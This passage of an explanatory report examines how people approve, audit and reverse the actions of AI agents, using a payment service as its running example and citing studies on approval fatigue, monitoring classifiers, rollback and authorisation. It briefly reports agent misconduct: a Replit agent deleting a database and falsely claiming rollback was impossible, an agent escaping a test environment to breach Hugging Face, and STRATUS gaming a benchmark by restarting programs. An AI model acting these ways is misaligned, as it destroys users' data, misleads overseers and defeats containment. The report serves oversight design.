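Even with the link, the owner can't foresee every case. Suppose a developer changes one of Nair's six programs in August so that it holds unsent refunds in memory. In October the agent restarts it, every check passes, and the refunds disappear. Nair had approved restarts of stateless programs, and nobody had told her about the refunds. An entry that read "approved by Priya Nair" would be wrong, because she never decided that the agent could restart a program holding refunds.

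That is a good reason for the record to distinguish a policy's owner from a named approver, but the link to Nair is still useful. She chose to list the programs by name instead of requiring a check, before each restart, that the program held nothing in memory, and she decided how long the list would stay valid without a review. She can explain both choices and correct the rule before the next restart. A human approver might not have saved the refunds either, since an engineer woken at 03:10 might not have known about them.

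## Whether naming an approver makes anyone accountable

Suppose the payment agent had asked for confirmation before the restart that lost the refunds, and the engineer it woke at 03:10 had agreed. The refunds would still be gone, and the log would show her as the named approver. Her colleagues would expect her to answer for the loss, which means explaining her decision and accepting the consequences if it was careless. The argument for holding her to account is:

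1. Each change has an identified approver.
2. The approver could have refused it.
3. The approver had the time, information and skill to judge it.
4. Therefore the approver can fairly answer for it.

An approval record is good evidence of who approved a change, but weak evidence that the approver could judge it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a stricter condition called tracing, which requires a link from the system's behaviour to a human who understood and could influence it.

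### Whether there is an approver who can refuse

An organisation can make sure that every change has an identified approver, but many people who use agents don't keep the records this requires. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of programmers who work with AI agents, found that only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. Other users approve everything at once. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. A user who chooses that mode is not the named approver of any particular change.

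Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. Part of the gap must come from the content of the requests, since there is more to disagree with in a plan than in a command to list some files.

Refusing is harder when it does harm. At 03:10, a refusal leaves shops unable to take payments, and the engineer may have no better remedy. Company targets can also discourage refusals. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Rejecting a pull request there worked against the goal, although the study didn't measure whether reviewers felt that pressure. An approver can realistically refuse only if she has a safe alternative, such as waking a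 second engineer, and a manager who doesn't hold refusals against her.

### Whether approvers catch bad requests

People who answer many permission requests tend to stop reading them closely, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. The company reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is little evidence of fatigue, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% if 97% of the requests were harmless. It would be more useful to know how many dangerous requests people approve.

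Anthropic tried to measure how often people refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid professional testers who did programming work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

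In auto mode, a classifier rather than a person checks each action. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), and the testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Requiring both checks would have blocked 943 commands, less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone.

This is weak evidence about the payment service. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it published the results while announcing that auto mode would become the default on most of its subscription plans. The testers weren't risking their own systems, and an engineer protecting her employer's payments would probably do better. The drop late in a session may also be partly a selection effect, if the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

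Even an attentive approver may lack the information she needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

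Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it, can affect people even when they are not fatigued. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if the correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI.

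However, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, whereas many of the others paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake. The organisation should therefore choose approvers who know the payment service well.

### What happened when requests doubled

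A study by He and colleagues covers 802 professional developers doing their own jobs at one company, and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025 but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled, so most of the extra work went into these approvals.

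A silent approval can still be careful, and the study found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly. Automated review had also spread from about 19% of pull requests to 84%, which may have caught some errors. But He and colleagues warn that their measures miss outages and problems that develop slowly. The company was also unusually well supplied with AI tools, so results may differ elsewhere. The study is good evidence that human scrutiny decreased, but it doesn't show that this caused harm.

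*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in public projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each reviewer's history to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths of the reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient. But the agents' code may have improved, which would make the higher approval rate reasonable.

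The decline in review may be concentrated among the heaviest users of automation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed public code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when weighted by contributor. Among "fleet operators", the group with the most automated activity, the rate was below 30%.

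All these studies concern code, which usually passes further tests before it reaches a live system. Bilal and colleagues surveyed network and IT operations and found no study devoted mainly to how people oversee an operational agent over a long period. For example, nobody has measured how closely an on-call engineer reads a request after six months of successful restarts.

### A day with 400 requests

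The number of requests alone can make the third premise false. Suppose the payment agent sends one approver 400 requests a day, and a proper check takes two minutes. She has to read the exact change, look at the current state of the target and confirm that someone could undo the change. Checking every request would take her 13 hours and 20 minutes a day, without a break.

If she has six hours a day for reviews, she can check 180 requests properly. To finish all 400, she has to average 54 seconds each. If she spends five seconds on each, she finishes in 33 minutes, and the log contains the same 400 signed approvals as if she had studied every one. Recording how long each request was open on her screen would show the difference, although a long time doesn't prove that she read it.

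The organisation can do this calculation before anything goes wrong. If it still gives her 400 requests a day, it can't later claim that she had time to judge them.

### How a name can make things worse

If the approver couldn't judge the change, naming her in the record may do more harm than good. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human who had little control over the system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In the cases Elish describes, the human takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

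A careful approval record could make an investigation more likely to stop at the approver. An investigator who searches the log for a responsible person finds her name first, even though she did not choose the model, design the screen or decide how many requests she would get. If the investigation stops there, the people who made those choices escape scrutiny, and the next approver faces the same conditions.

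In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green draws on 41 policy documents to argue that people generally can't provide the oversight such policies expect of them. Green concludes that the policies create a false sense of security, which makes flawed algorithms seem acceptable and helps the agencies and vendors behind them avoid accountability.

On this view, an approval step can increase the total risk. A manager who would not otherwise let the payment agent change the firewall might allow it because a person must approve each change. If ten of the 1,000 changes the agent proposed in a year were dangerous and approvers caught 13.6% of those ten, eight or nine dangerous changes would still reach the firewall.

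The philosopher Andreas Matthias questioned in 2004 whether anyone can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control its behaviour. When that behaviour depends on what the machine has learned, neither its maker nor its operator may meet that condition. Matthias called the result a responsibility gap. Naming an approver would not close such a gap, because she couldn't predict the agent's behaviour either.

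Matthias's argument is weaker against approval of an exact change than against approval of a goal or a broad policy. Ines Moreau can judge whether the firewall should block 256 particular addresses without predicting what the agent will do. When someone approves a goal or a broad policy, the agent makes choices that no human sees beforehand.

### Fewer requests and better checks

One remedy is to send people fewer requests and let written rules decide the rest, as *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends. If such rules left the approver 40 of the payment agent's 400 daily requests, she could spend nine minutes on each within her six hours.

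In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this trade-off with 125 agent actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. In one version, the approver made no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then her reliability fell by two percentage points with each further request until it reached 20%. When she had to review every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When software sent her only 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, even though the software let some of them pass. No real person took part, and the result follows from the assumed fatigue, so the percentages are not forecasts. But if people tire in roughly this way, asking for more approvals can eventually make a system less safe.

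Adding an AI reviewer may not give people more time. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI review had as much trouble keeping up with the volume as those who did not.

An organisation can check whether the remaining approvals work by planting test cases among the real requests, as Anthropic did. Once a day, the payment service could show an approver a harmful firewall rule that the software would never carry out. If she caught 18 of 20 in a month, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate would run from about 70% to 97%. Approvers should know the tests exist. The tests should resemble real mistakes, or approvers will learn to recognise the tests instead. If every approver misses the same case, the screen is probably the cause.

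Limiting how many requests each person handles also helps. Requests above the limit should wait or go to another approver, and should never be approved automatically. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and getting a second opinion when someone has approved many requests in a row.

For the few most serious changes, the approver could decide what she would do before seeing the agent's proposal. Moreau would look at the suspicious traffic and choose which addresses to block, then compare her choice with the agent's. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites an experiment in which this kind of design reduced over-reliance on AI, although participants preferred and trusted designs that didn't require this step.

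### Responsibility for the conditions of approval

Even with these measures, the approver doesn't control how many requests the agent sends or how many colleagues share them. Bilal and colleagues hold the deployment's owner responsible, including for the authority granted, the design of the approval steps, monitoring and recovery. At the payment service, a policy's owner would answer for what the policy allows. The executive who set the agent's autonomy level would answer for whether approvers could cope with the resulting requests.

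This places responsibility on people who had control, which the people blamed in Elish's cases lacked. It also narrows Matthias's responsibility gap, because the executive can foresee that the agent will make mistakes and decide how much damage to allow, even if she can't predict the next one.

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) makes a similar point about a breach in July 2026. An agent escaped an internal OpenAI test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed each step, but OpenAI's staff had told the agent to attempt advanced attacks, reduced its tendency to refuse, and relied on containment that failed.

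Responsibility moved upward can become too general to affect anyone. A company that pays compensation after an outage may leave the next approver with the same 400 requests. DeBardeleben therefore argues that an organisation's liability must lead to preventive controls before the agent acts. When the executive sets an autonomy level, she could sign a statement of the expected number of requests, the time allowed for each and the lowest acceptable catch rate on planted tests. If the service later missed those figures, she would have to add approvers or lower the level.

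### What the approver's name is good for

Naming an approver can help people reconstruct events, deter carelessness and assign blame. The evidence is strongest for reconstruction. After the July breach, Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 of the agent's actions over several days. That shows the value of detailed logs more than of approvers' names, but a named approver can explain what the screen showed and why the change seemed safe. Bilal and colleagues recommend logging acceptances, modifications, rejections, overrides and emergency bypasses separately, so that investigators can see what kind of decision each person made.

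Naming an approver could plausibly deter careless approvals, but there is little direct evidence that it does. DeBardeleben argues that people act more carefully when a decision can affect their own future, whereas an agent has no career to lose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability. However, Yu and colleagues found more approvals and fewer comments over time on GitHub, which shows each reviewer's account name beside the review. With no anonymous reviewers for comparison, nobody can tell whether scrutiny would have declined further without the names.

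Blaming an approver because her name is in the log has the least support in the evidence. If most people shown a clear, planted danger miss it, missing one is weak evidence of unusual carelessness. Blame is fairer if the approver had a manageable workload, the screen showed the problem, she could have refused without penalty, and colleagues in the same conditions usually caught similar cases.

The engineer at 03:10 doesn't meet that standard, because she couldn't tell from the request that the program held refunds. Investigators would learn more by asking how a developer could make a listed program hold refunds without anyone reviewing the restart policy.

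## What a reversal does to a live system

A second restart would not bring back the refunds that the first one lost. Someone at the payment service would have to work out from other records which refunds were missing and send them again. That repair would be a reversal, an action meant to cancel the effect of an earlier one. It would also be a new change to a live system and could cause new errors, such as paying some customers twice. By then, other people would have been changing the system for hours, so the repair would not start from the conditions of 03:10.

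### Four responses to a bad change

Suppose the payment agent raises a shop's rate limit from 300 to 900 requests a minute. A thief uses the extra capacity to test stolen card numbers, and some of the tests go through as charges. The organisation can respond in four ways.

The organisation can restore the saved state by setting the limit back to 300, which slows the thief down but leaves the charges in place. It can take a compensating action, which offsets an effect nobody can erase, by refunding the cardholders. Their statements will then show both a charge and a refund, and a few cardholders may have gone overdrawn before the refund arrived. If the shop did need more capacity, the organisation can replace the faulty change with a corrected one, such as a limit of 500. It can also just stop the agent from raising any more limits, but this limit then stays at 900 and the thief can carry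 on.

Only restoring and compensating are reversals. In this case, the organisation would probably stop the agent, restore the limit and refund the charges. The record should list each action separately, because a colleague who reads only that someone "rolled back" the change can't tell whether the cardholders have their money.

### Undoing a chain of steps

In an ordinary database transaction, either every step takes effect or none does. That becomes impractical when the steps take a long time or run in different companies' systems. The saga pattern, from database research, splits such a job into small transactions and pairs each one with a compensating transaction. If a step fails, the software runs the compensations for the completed steps, normally starting with the latest. For example, an order might reserve an item, charge a card and book a courier. If no courier is available, the software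 refunds the card and then releases the item. Everyone can see the intermediate steps, so the customer may notice the charge and call the bank before the refund arrives.

Tallam (2026) applies sagas to agents in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*. In this design, a "reasoning plane" decides whether an action may proceed, and four other planes enforce the decision in the network, identity systems, devices and data. Rollback, one of six ways to intervene, returns the agent to a checkpoint (a saved copy of its own state) and runs a compensating action for each outside effect the agent has caused since then.

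Restoring the agent and refunding the customer can each fail without the other. If the software restores the agent but the refund fails, the customer still has the charge and the agent has no record of making it.

Tallam's definition requires inverse actions only "if available", because some actions, such as sending an email, have no inverse. The design therefore sorts actions in advance by whether they can be compensated for, and the policy must explicitly permit any that cannot. Compensation is also difficult when several agents work on the same data, because cancelling one agent's action may disturb another's. Tallam proposes detecting such conflicts but does not specify how. The paper measures the core of the decision-making software and leaves evaluation of the full system to later work.

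Rollback is rare in research on agents that keep information between tasks. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works on such agents and found that 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, while only 27 offered any rollback mechanism. Those mechanisms include correcting a fact in the agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. Ding and colleagues consider the last kind the rarest, and it is the kind the payment service needs most. They describe their collection as a map of the field rather than a complete count.

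### Restoring a database to 10:00

Suppose the payment service takes 30 orders a minute. At 10:05, the agent runs a faulty script that puts the wrong amount on 40 of yesterday's orders. At 10:20, an engineer notices and restores the whole database from a copy made at 10:00. The 40 amounts are correct again, but the 600 orders that customers placed after 10:00 have disappeared.

Returning the database to its 10:00 state doesn't undo what has happened outside it. The bank has charged the customers' cards, and the shops have sent confirmations. A customer who can't find an order may place it again and pay twice. If the database numbers orders in sequence, its counter has also gone back, so new orders will get numbers that the bank already associates with the missing ones. Refunds that the service sent at 10:10 now look unsent, and the program may send them again.

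This restoration breaks the no-wider-effect rule, because the script changed 40 orders and the restoration removed 600 others. Whoever authorises it has to know about the 600, because removing them is a much bigger decision than repairing 40. The service is still working, so there is time for a more careful repair, which an outage might not allow. The engineer can load the 10:00 copy into a separate database, look up the 40 correct amounts and write only those back. Before each write, the software should check that the order still has the amount the script gave it. If it doesn't, perhaps because a colleague changed it at 10:15, the software should leave the order alone and alert someone.

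*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested similar methods on small artificial files and databases. In each file test, an agent edited a file, another edit followed, and software then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the later edit in all eight tests. A stricter method restored a file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, so it left all eight for a person to resolve. A third method, which merged the versions, removed the agent's edit and kept the later one in the four tests where the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged in the four where they were on the same line.

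In a database test, the agent created a table and another writer later added a row to it. Undoing the agent's action deleted the table, including the new row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a check that compared the two states would have passed. In another test, a conditional write, like the one for the 40 orders, avoided such losses. It restored the old value when only other rows had changed, and did nothing when the same row had changed.

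An undo command can also undo the wrong change. Git, a program for tracking versions of code, has a command that removes the latest recorded change. In one test, a contributor recorded a change after the agent's, and the command removed the contributor's change from the history and left the agent's in place.

These tests prove that such losses can happen, but not how often they do. In the tests, the later edits always came before the undo started. On a busy payment service, new orders would arrive while the undo was running, a case Waghmare and Sufi did not test.

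### An agent that undoes its own repairs

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes four agents that divide the work of detecting a fault in a cloud system, diagnosing it, trying to repair it and, if the repair fails, undoing the repair. The goal is that a failed repair never leaves the system worse than the agents found it.

To decide what counts as worse, STRATUS calculates a severity score for the system's state, s:

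μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

Here |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| the number of broken service commitments, |L| the number of unhealthy machines, and the w's are weights. STRATUS records the state, runs a repair of at most 20 commands, and calculates the score again. If the score is no higher than before, it keeps the repair. Otherwise the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last.

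The score may rise during a repair. In one of the paper's examples, it goes from 12 to 18 while the agent moves programs off a faulty machine, then drops to 9, so the repair stays in place. In another, a bad software version raises the score from 15 to 30, and undoing the change brings it back to 15.

The STRATUS undo agent works through a list of recorded changes without making judgements. It restores only the resources that the commands affected, which is much narrower than restoring a whole database. STRATUS rejects commands that it cannot undo, or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

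Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a benchmark that creates faults in a simulated cloud service. Using the model GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine problems (69.2%) when it could undo a failed attempt before retrying, three when it could retry without undoing, and two when it had a single attempt. This suggests that failed repairs interfere with later ones, and that undoing them makes retrying worthwhile. With only 13 problems, though, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 42% to 87% for retrying with undo and from about 8% to 50% for retrying without it.

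STRATUS also solved nine of 18 problems on a second benchmark, ITBench. In eight ITBench problems, however, it exploited the fact that restarting the affected program cleared the artificial fault. Chen and colleagues warn that this may not work on real faults. The models date from 2024, so newer ones might do better. The evidence is also limited beyond STRATUS. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, concludes that the evidence for rollback and related safeguards in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

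The guarantee that severity never ends up higher rests on the strong assumptions that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undo restores the earlier state exactly. STRATUS can make its own agents take turns, but customers keep placing orders while those agents work. The severity score also covers only alerts, service commitments and machines. If an agent restored the payment database to 10:00, every machine could be healthy and every alert clear, but the score would not count the 600 missing orders.

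### Replit and PocketOS

The Replit agent that erased a live database in July 2025 wrongly told its user that a rollback was impossible. If the user had believed this, the loss could have become permanent. The user might also have started re-entering data by hand, and a later restoration would have erased the new entries. An agent's claim that something is irreversible therefore needs the same independent check as its claim that a task is complete. Someone should look for saved copies in the platform's own tools before anyone writes new data to the damaged system.

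In April 2026, a single call deleted PocketOS's production volume along with the database's backups. The database had seemed to be backed up, but the deletion left PocketOS with no accessible backups.

The call that deleted that database also destroyed its backups. Before the call, a reviewer relying on those backups could reasonably have rated the deletion as recoverable. A backup makes an action reversible only if it survives the action, so an organisation should keep at least one copy that none of the agent's credentials can delete. It should also practise restoring from that copy to check that it is readable.

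### Classes of reversibility

An organisation can record in advance how far someone could undo each action. Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes and suggest a level of freedom for each. This report adds the examples from the payment service.

| Class | What someone can do afterwards | Suggested rule | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing needs undoing | Act alone | Read payment logs |
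| R1, restorable | Put back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | Edit an internal file that has a saved copy |
| R2, compensable | Reach an acceptable result at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Charge a shop a fee that the service can refund |
| R3, hard to recover | Recover through a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Rotate a credential |
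| R4, irreversible | Nothing that recalls or offsets the effect | Never act alone | Email customer data to an outsider |

R1 requires that someone saved the earlier state in full, that the agent can restore it without help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The agent can set a shop's rate limit back to 300, but the third condition fails if a thief has already used the higher limit.

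A registry assigns each tool a class and gives a reason. If a tool has several effects, the most serious one determines the class. Rules can lower the class for particular uses, such as previewing an edit without saving it, but an input that matches no rule keeps the tool's original class. If a tool isn't in the registry, the software can use its developer's labels if the organisation trusts them. Without trusted labels, the tool is R4.

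Under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, an organisation can also lower an action to R1 by saving the earlier state, as long as the software confirms the copy before the action runs. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* never lets a backup change an action's class. PocketOS is a good reason to prefer the stricter rule. Waghmare and Sufi's rule is defensible if the agent can't reach the copy, but their software checks only that someone has declared and confirmed a copy, not that the copy is complete.

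Assigning the classes takes judgement. The registry covers 536 tools, and Sufi reviewed 150 of them with suggestions from an AI. Of the resulting 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. Some of the disagreement was about whether to count everyone who might have seen a change. R3 also covers all changes to access, credentials and availability, so restarting a stateless program would probably be R3, like rotating the key to the bank connection. An organisation would therefore still need to assess impact separately before setting autonomy levels.

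To estimate how the classes would work in practice, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of agents, all based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted where their software would have required approval. Of these runs, 949 included an injected attack. The attack succeeded in 47, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of those. Their software would have required approval before all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that only separated reading from writing would have required it before 18.

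An agent can send data out in the address of a page it requests, so the software treated web requests as possible leaks once the agent had read data. This accounted for all 11 extra cases, and the count fell back to 18 when the researchers treated web requests as ordinary reading. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the software would have requested approval 1,904 times, against 1,895 for the simpler rule, so the classes would not have reduced the number of requests that approvers get. The replay can't show whether anyone would have refused the dangerous actions, or what the agents would have done next.

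### Permissions, budgets and approvals that come back

Suppose an administrator at the payment service removed a former contractor's access at 10:12. If the database also stores access rights, restoring the 10:00 copy gives the contractor access again, and no log entry shows anyone granting it. Restoring the copy can also make a spent budget or a used approval available again.

Restoring an agent's checkpoint carries a similar risk. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends $500 to a man called Bob, then contacts a confirmation service that Bob controls. The service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The software restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer, so the agent sends the money again and Bob gets $1,000 in total.

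Banks usually prevent duplicate payments by ignoring a second request with the same reference number. That works for ordinary programs, which repeat a request exactly. But when an agent is restored from a checkpoint, its language model writes the request again and may generate a new reference number, which makes the second transfer look like a separate payment. In tests with a simulated bank, all ten restored agents paid twice, while none of the ten agents that weren't restored did. The payment service could reduce the risk by having ordinary software choose the reference number and save it before the transfer.

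An employee could also abuse the rewind feature to reuse an approval. Suppose a manager gives an agent a single-use approval to delete Alice's data, and the agent does so. The employee then rewinds the agent to just after the approval and tells it to delete Bob's data. The restored agent still has the approval and no record of using it. In tests, both attempts succeeded when the receiving system checked only that the approval was genuine, but the system rejected every attempt when it kept its own list of used approvals.

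Schrock's receipts, which tie each approval to one exact action, would block the deletion of Bob's data even without such a list. The list is still needed to stop the agent from repeating the approved action, but it may not survive the restoration. Zheng, Yang and colleagues cite a reported fault in HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, in which single-use tokens reappeared after someone restored a saved copy.

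They also collected reports of repeated or leftover effects from 12 agent frameworks and found that none guarantees that an action happens only once. They propose a program, ACRFence, that keeps a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restoration, a language model compares each new request with the log. If the request is equivalent to a logged one, ACRFence returns the old result without repeating the action. Otherwise, it blocks the request until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work. The researchers have not built ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the language model's comparison could be wrong. A later paper, *Resume Means Resume* (2026), defines more precisely what software must guarantee when it resumes an agent, tests five frameworks against that definition and offers a fix.

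An agent can lose track of a payment even when nothing has been restored. In an example from *UndoBench* (2026), a payment provider charges a card but its reply gets lost, so the agent sees only a timeout. If the agent assumes the charge failed and tries again, the customer pays twice. If it assumes the charge succeeded and issues a refund, it may refund money that nobody paid. The agent has to find out whether the charge went through before it repeats or reverses it. *UndoBench* tests this ability separately from ordinary competence, with 36 workflows and 36 faults.

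*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) covers agents that can edit their own code and replace themselves with new versions. In its design, each version is a new "generation" with its own identity and serial number, and a ledger outside the agent records what each generation may do and has spent. Returning to old code also creates a new generation, which needs fresh evidence and authorisation even if the code is identical to an earlier version's.

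Suppose generation 7 of the payment agent has a refund budget of $100 and has spent $90 when generation 8 replaces it. Generation 8 gets at most the remaining $10. If generation 8 is faulty and an engineer brings back the old code, that code runs as generation 9 and can spend only what is left of the $10. Similarly, if someone has revoked an ancestor's authority, every later generation that depends on that authority loses it too, including one that was offline at the time.

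Zhu and Wang prove these properties under ten assumptions. They assume, among other things, that every action that matters passes through the system's checks, that the records are authentic and complete, that the ledger makes each change in full or not at all, and that nobody rewrites its history. The design can't undo a payment that has already gone out.

Zhu and Wang ran 32 test cases through two interfaces, and the prototype made the expected decision in all 64 runs. A simpler rule, which checks each new version separately against its predecessor's limits, would have got 29 of the 32 cases right. One of its mistakes was letting two successors each have a full copy of the same budget. The prototype also recovered correctly from crashes at 16 chosen points. But Zhu and Wang wrote the cases themselves, and the prototype doesn't verify who is calling it. They also ran the 32 cases with two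 public self-modifying systems, without building the design into either one.

For the payment service, the most important of the ten assumptions is that the ledger never reverts to an earlier state. If the ledger were in the same database as the orders, restoring the 10:00 copy would bring back every dollar of budget the agent had spent since then. The organisation should therefore keep permissions, budgets and used approvals in a separate store that isn't affected by restoring the database. If these records share a database with the orders, the engineer has to recover the missing 20 minutes of revocations, spending and used approvals from other logs and re-enter them before the agent or anyone else reconnects.

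## The rule that a reversal needs the same or stronger authorisation

The engineer who restores the 10:00 copy of the payment database may be entitled to repair orders but not to give the former contractor his access back. Before a reversal runs, someone therefore has to check whether the people behind it have enough authority (the same-or-stronger rule) and whether it affects more than the change it is meant to cancel (the no-wider-effect rule).

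### The two parts, stated exactly

Call the original change c and the reversal r. A(c) and A(r) are the authorisations they received. N(r) is the authorisation that r would need as a fresh change, if nobody had ever made c. Writing X ≽ Y for "X is at least as strong as Y", the same-or-stronger rule requires both

A(r) ≽ A(c) and A(r) ≽ N(r).

For the no-wider-effect rule, E(x) is everything that x alters in the live system, including settings, records, access rights and what people can do as a result. The rule requires

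E(r) ⊆ E(c),

which means that every effect of the reversal lies within the effects of the original.

The comparison with N(r) is necessary because a change and its reversal can carry very different risks. An on-call engineer might be allowed to close a firewall port alone, since the worst result is usually a broken connection. Reopening it exposes a machine to outsiders and may need the head of security's approval. If the rule used only A(c), the engineer's authority to close ports would also let her reopen them.

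The authorisation a reversal needs depends on what it would change at the time it runs. Suppose an agent cuts the number of copies of a program from six to four, and a colleague later sets it to five. Restoring it to six would undo the colleague's change as well as the agent's, so the reversal must either leave the setting alone or have authorisation at least as strong as the colleague's change received. An organisation can still make a wider repair, but anything beyond reversing the agent's change is a separate change and needs its own approval.

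A reversal can stay within the scope of the original action without having strong enough authorisation, and vice versa. For example, if an on-call engineer lifts only the address block that the head of security approved, the effect is no wider than the original, but the authorisation is too weak.

*Everything Is a VisionBlock* (2026), which presents a design for content that people edit by chatting with software, describes the opposite failure. An editor may choose which version of the content is current but may not change anyone's permissions. If the software saved permissions with the content, an editor who restored yesterday's version would also restore yesterday's looser permissions, which the paper calls "rollback as privilege escalation". The design therefore keeps permissions in a separate database and records every change to them in a log that nobody can roll back.

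### Ranking authorisations

A single score for strength would hide differences between approvals. Zhu and Wang face a similar problem when they compare what different versions of an agent may do. They treat one grant of authority as falling within another only if its permitted effects, budgets and number of simultaneous holders all fall within the other's. A grant to refund $500 and a grant to restart programs therefore can't be ranked against each other. Zhu and Wang rank grants to agents, not approvals, but approvals can be compared in the same way, with one called stronger only if it is weaker in no respect.

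For approvals, the two respects that matter most are who stands behind the decision and whether anyone judged this particular change. The comparison works as follows:

- **Individuals.** For a given action class, one person is at least as strong as another if she may approve everything the other may.
- **Groups.** One group is at least as strong as another if each member of the second can be paired with a different member of the first who is at least as strong.
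- **Policies.** A policy carries the authority of the people who approved it, but only for changes that its text covers. Those people judged a kind of change in advance, so a policy approval is weaker in that respect than a decision about the specific change.

Mathematicians call such a ranking a partial order. It is partial because some pairs of authorisations can't be ranked against each other. Every authorisation is at least as strong as itself, and if X is at least as strong as Y and Y is at least as strong as Z, then X is at least as strong as Z. If X and Y are each at least as strong as the other, they have the same strength, as two engineers with identical authority do.

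Counting the members of a group is reliable only if they decide independently. If the head of security administers an assistant's approval account, the two count as one approver because they belong to a single trust domain, as Wu and colleagues use the term.

### When two authorisations cannot be compared

Suppose an executive signs a policy under which the agent blocks any address on a shared fraud list, and the agent blocks a legitimate shop. The on-call engineer examines the case and wants to lift the block. The executive has more authority than she does but never looked at this shop, so the two authorisations can't be ranked as stronger, weaker or equal.

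If an authorisation can't be ranked against the original, the safe default is to treat it as not enough. The engineer can't lift the block with her approval alone, and an executive's general policy doesn't let the agent cancel a block that an engineer approved after studying it. The reversal needs an authorisation at least as strong as each of the two, and the simplest way to get one is to combine the engineer's judgement of the case with consent from the executive or someone of equal authority.

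The executive should consent to reversals in the policy itself, so that nobody has to wake them for every wrongly blocked shop. The policy could allow on-call engineers to lift the blocks it created, one address at a time. Each reversal would then rest on both the executive's authority and the engineer's judgement. A named approver can also consent in advance. For example, when Ines Moreau, the head of security, approves a block, she could add that the agent may lift it if more than 1% of legitimate payments fail within the next hour.

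This rule cannot settle some disagreements, such as when two department heads with separate powers want opposite settings. The organisation then needs a person whose authority covers both departments, and should name that person before the first dispute.

### Why the bar should be equal

The argument for the same-or-stronger rule is short:

1. A decision binds only if people with less authority cannot cancel it.
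2. A reversal can cancel a decision.
3. Therefore, if a decision is to bind, reversing it must take at least as much authority as making it.

Suppose two senior people must agree to close a port, but any on-call engineer can reopen it. By Wu and colleagues' method, the smallest group that can open the port is one engineer. The two senior people decide only whether the port is closed in the first place. After that, it stays closed only as long as no engineer on the rota reopens it.

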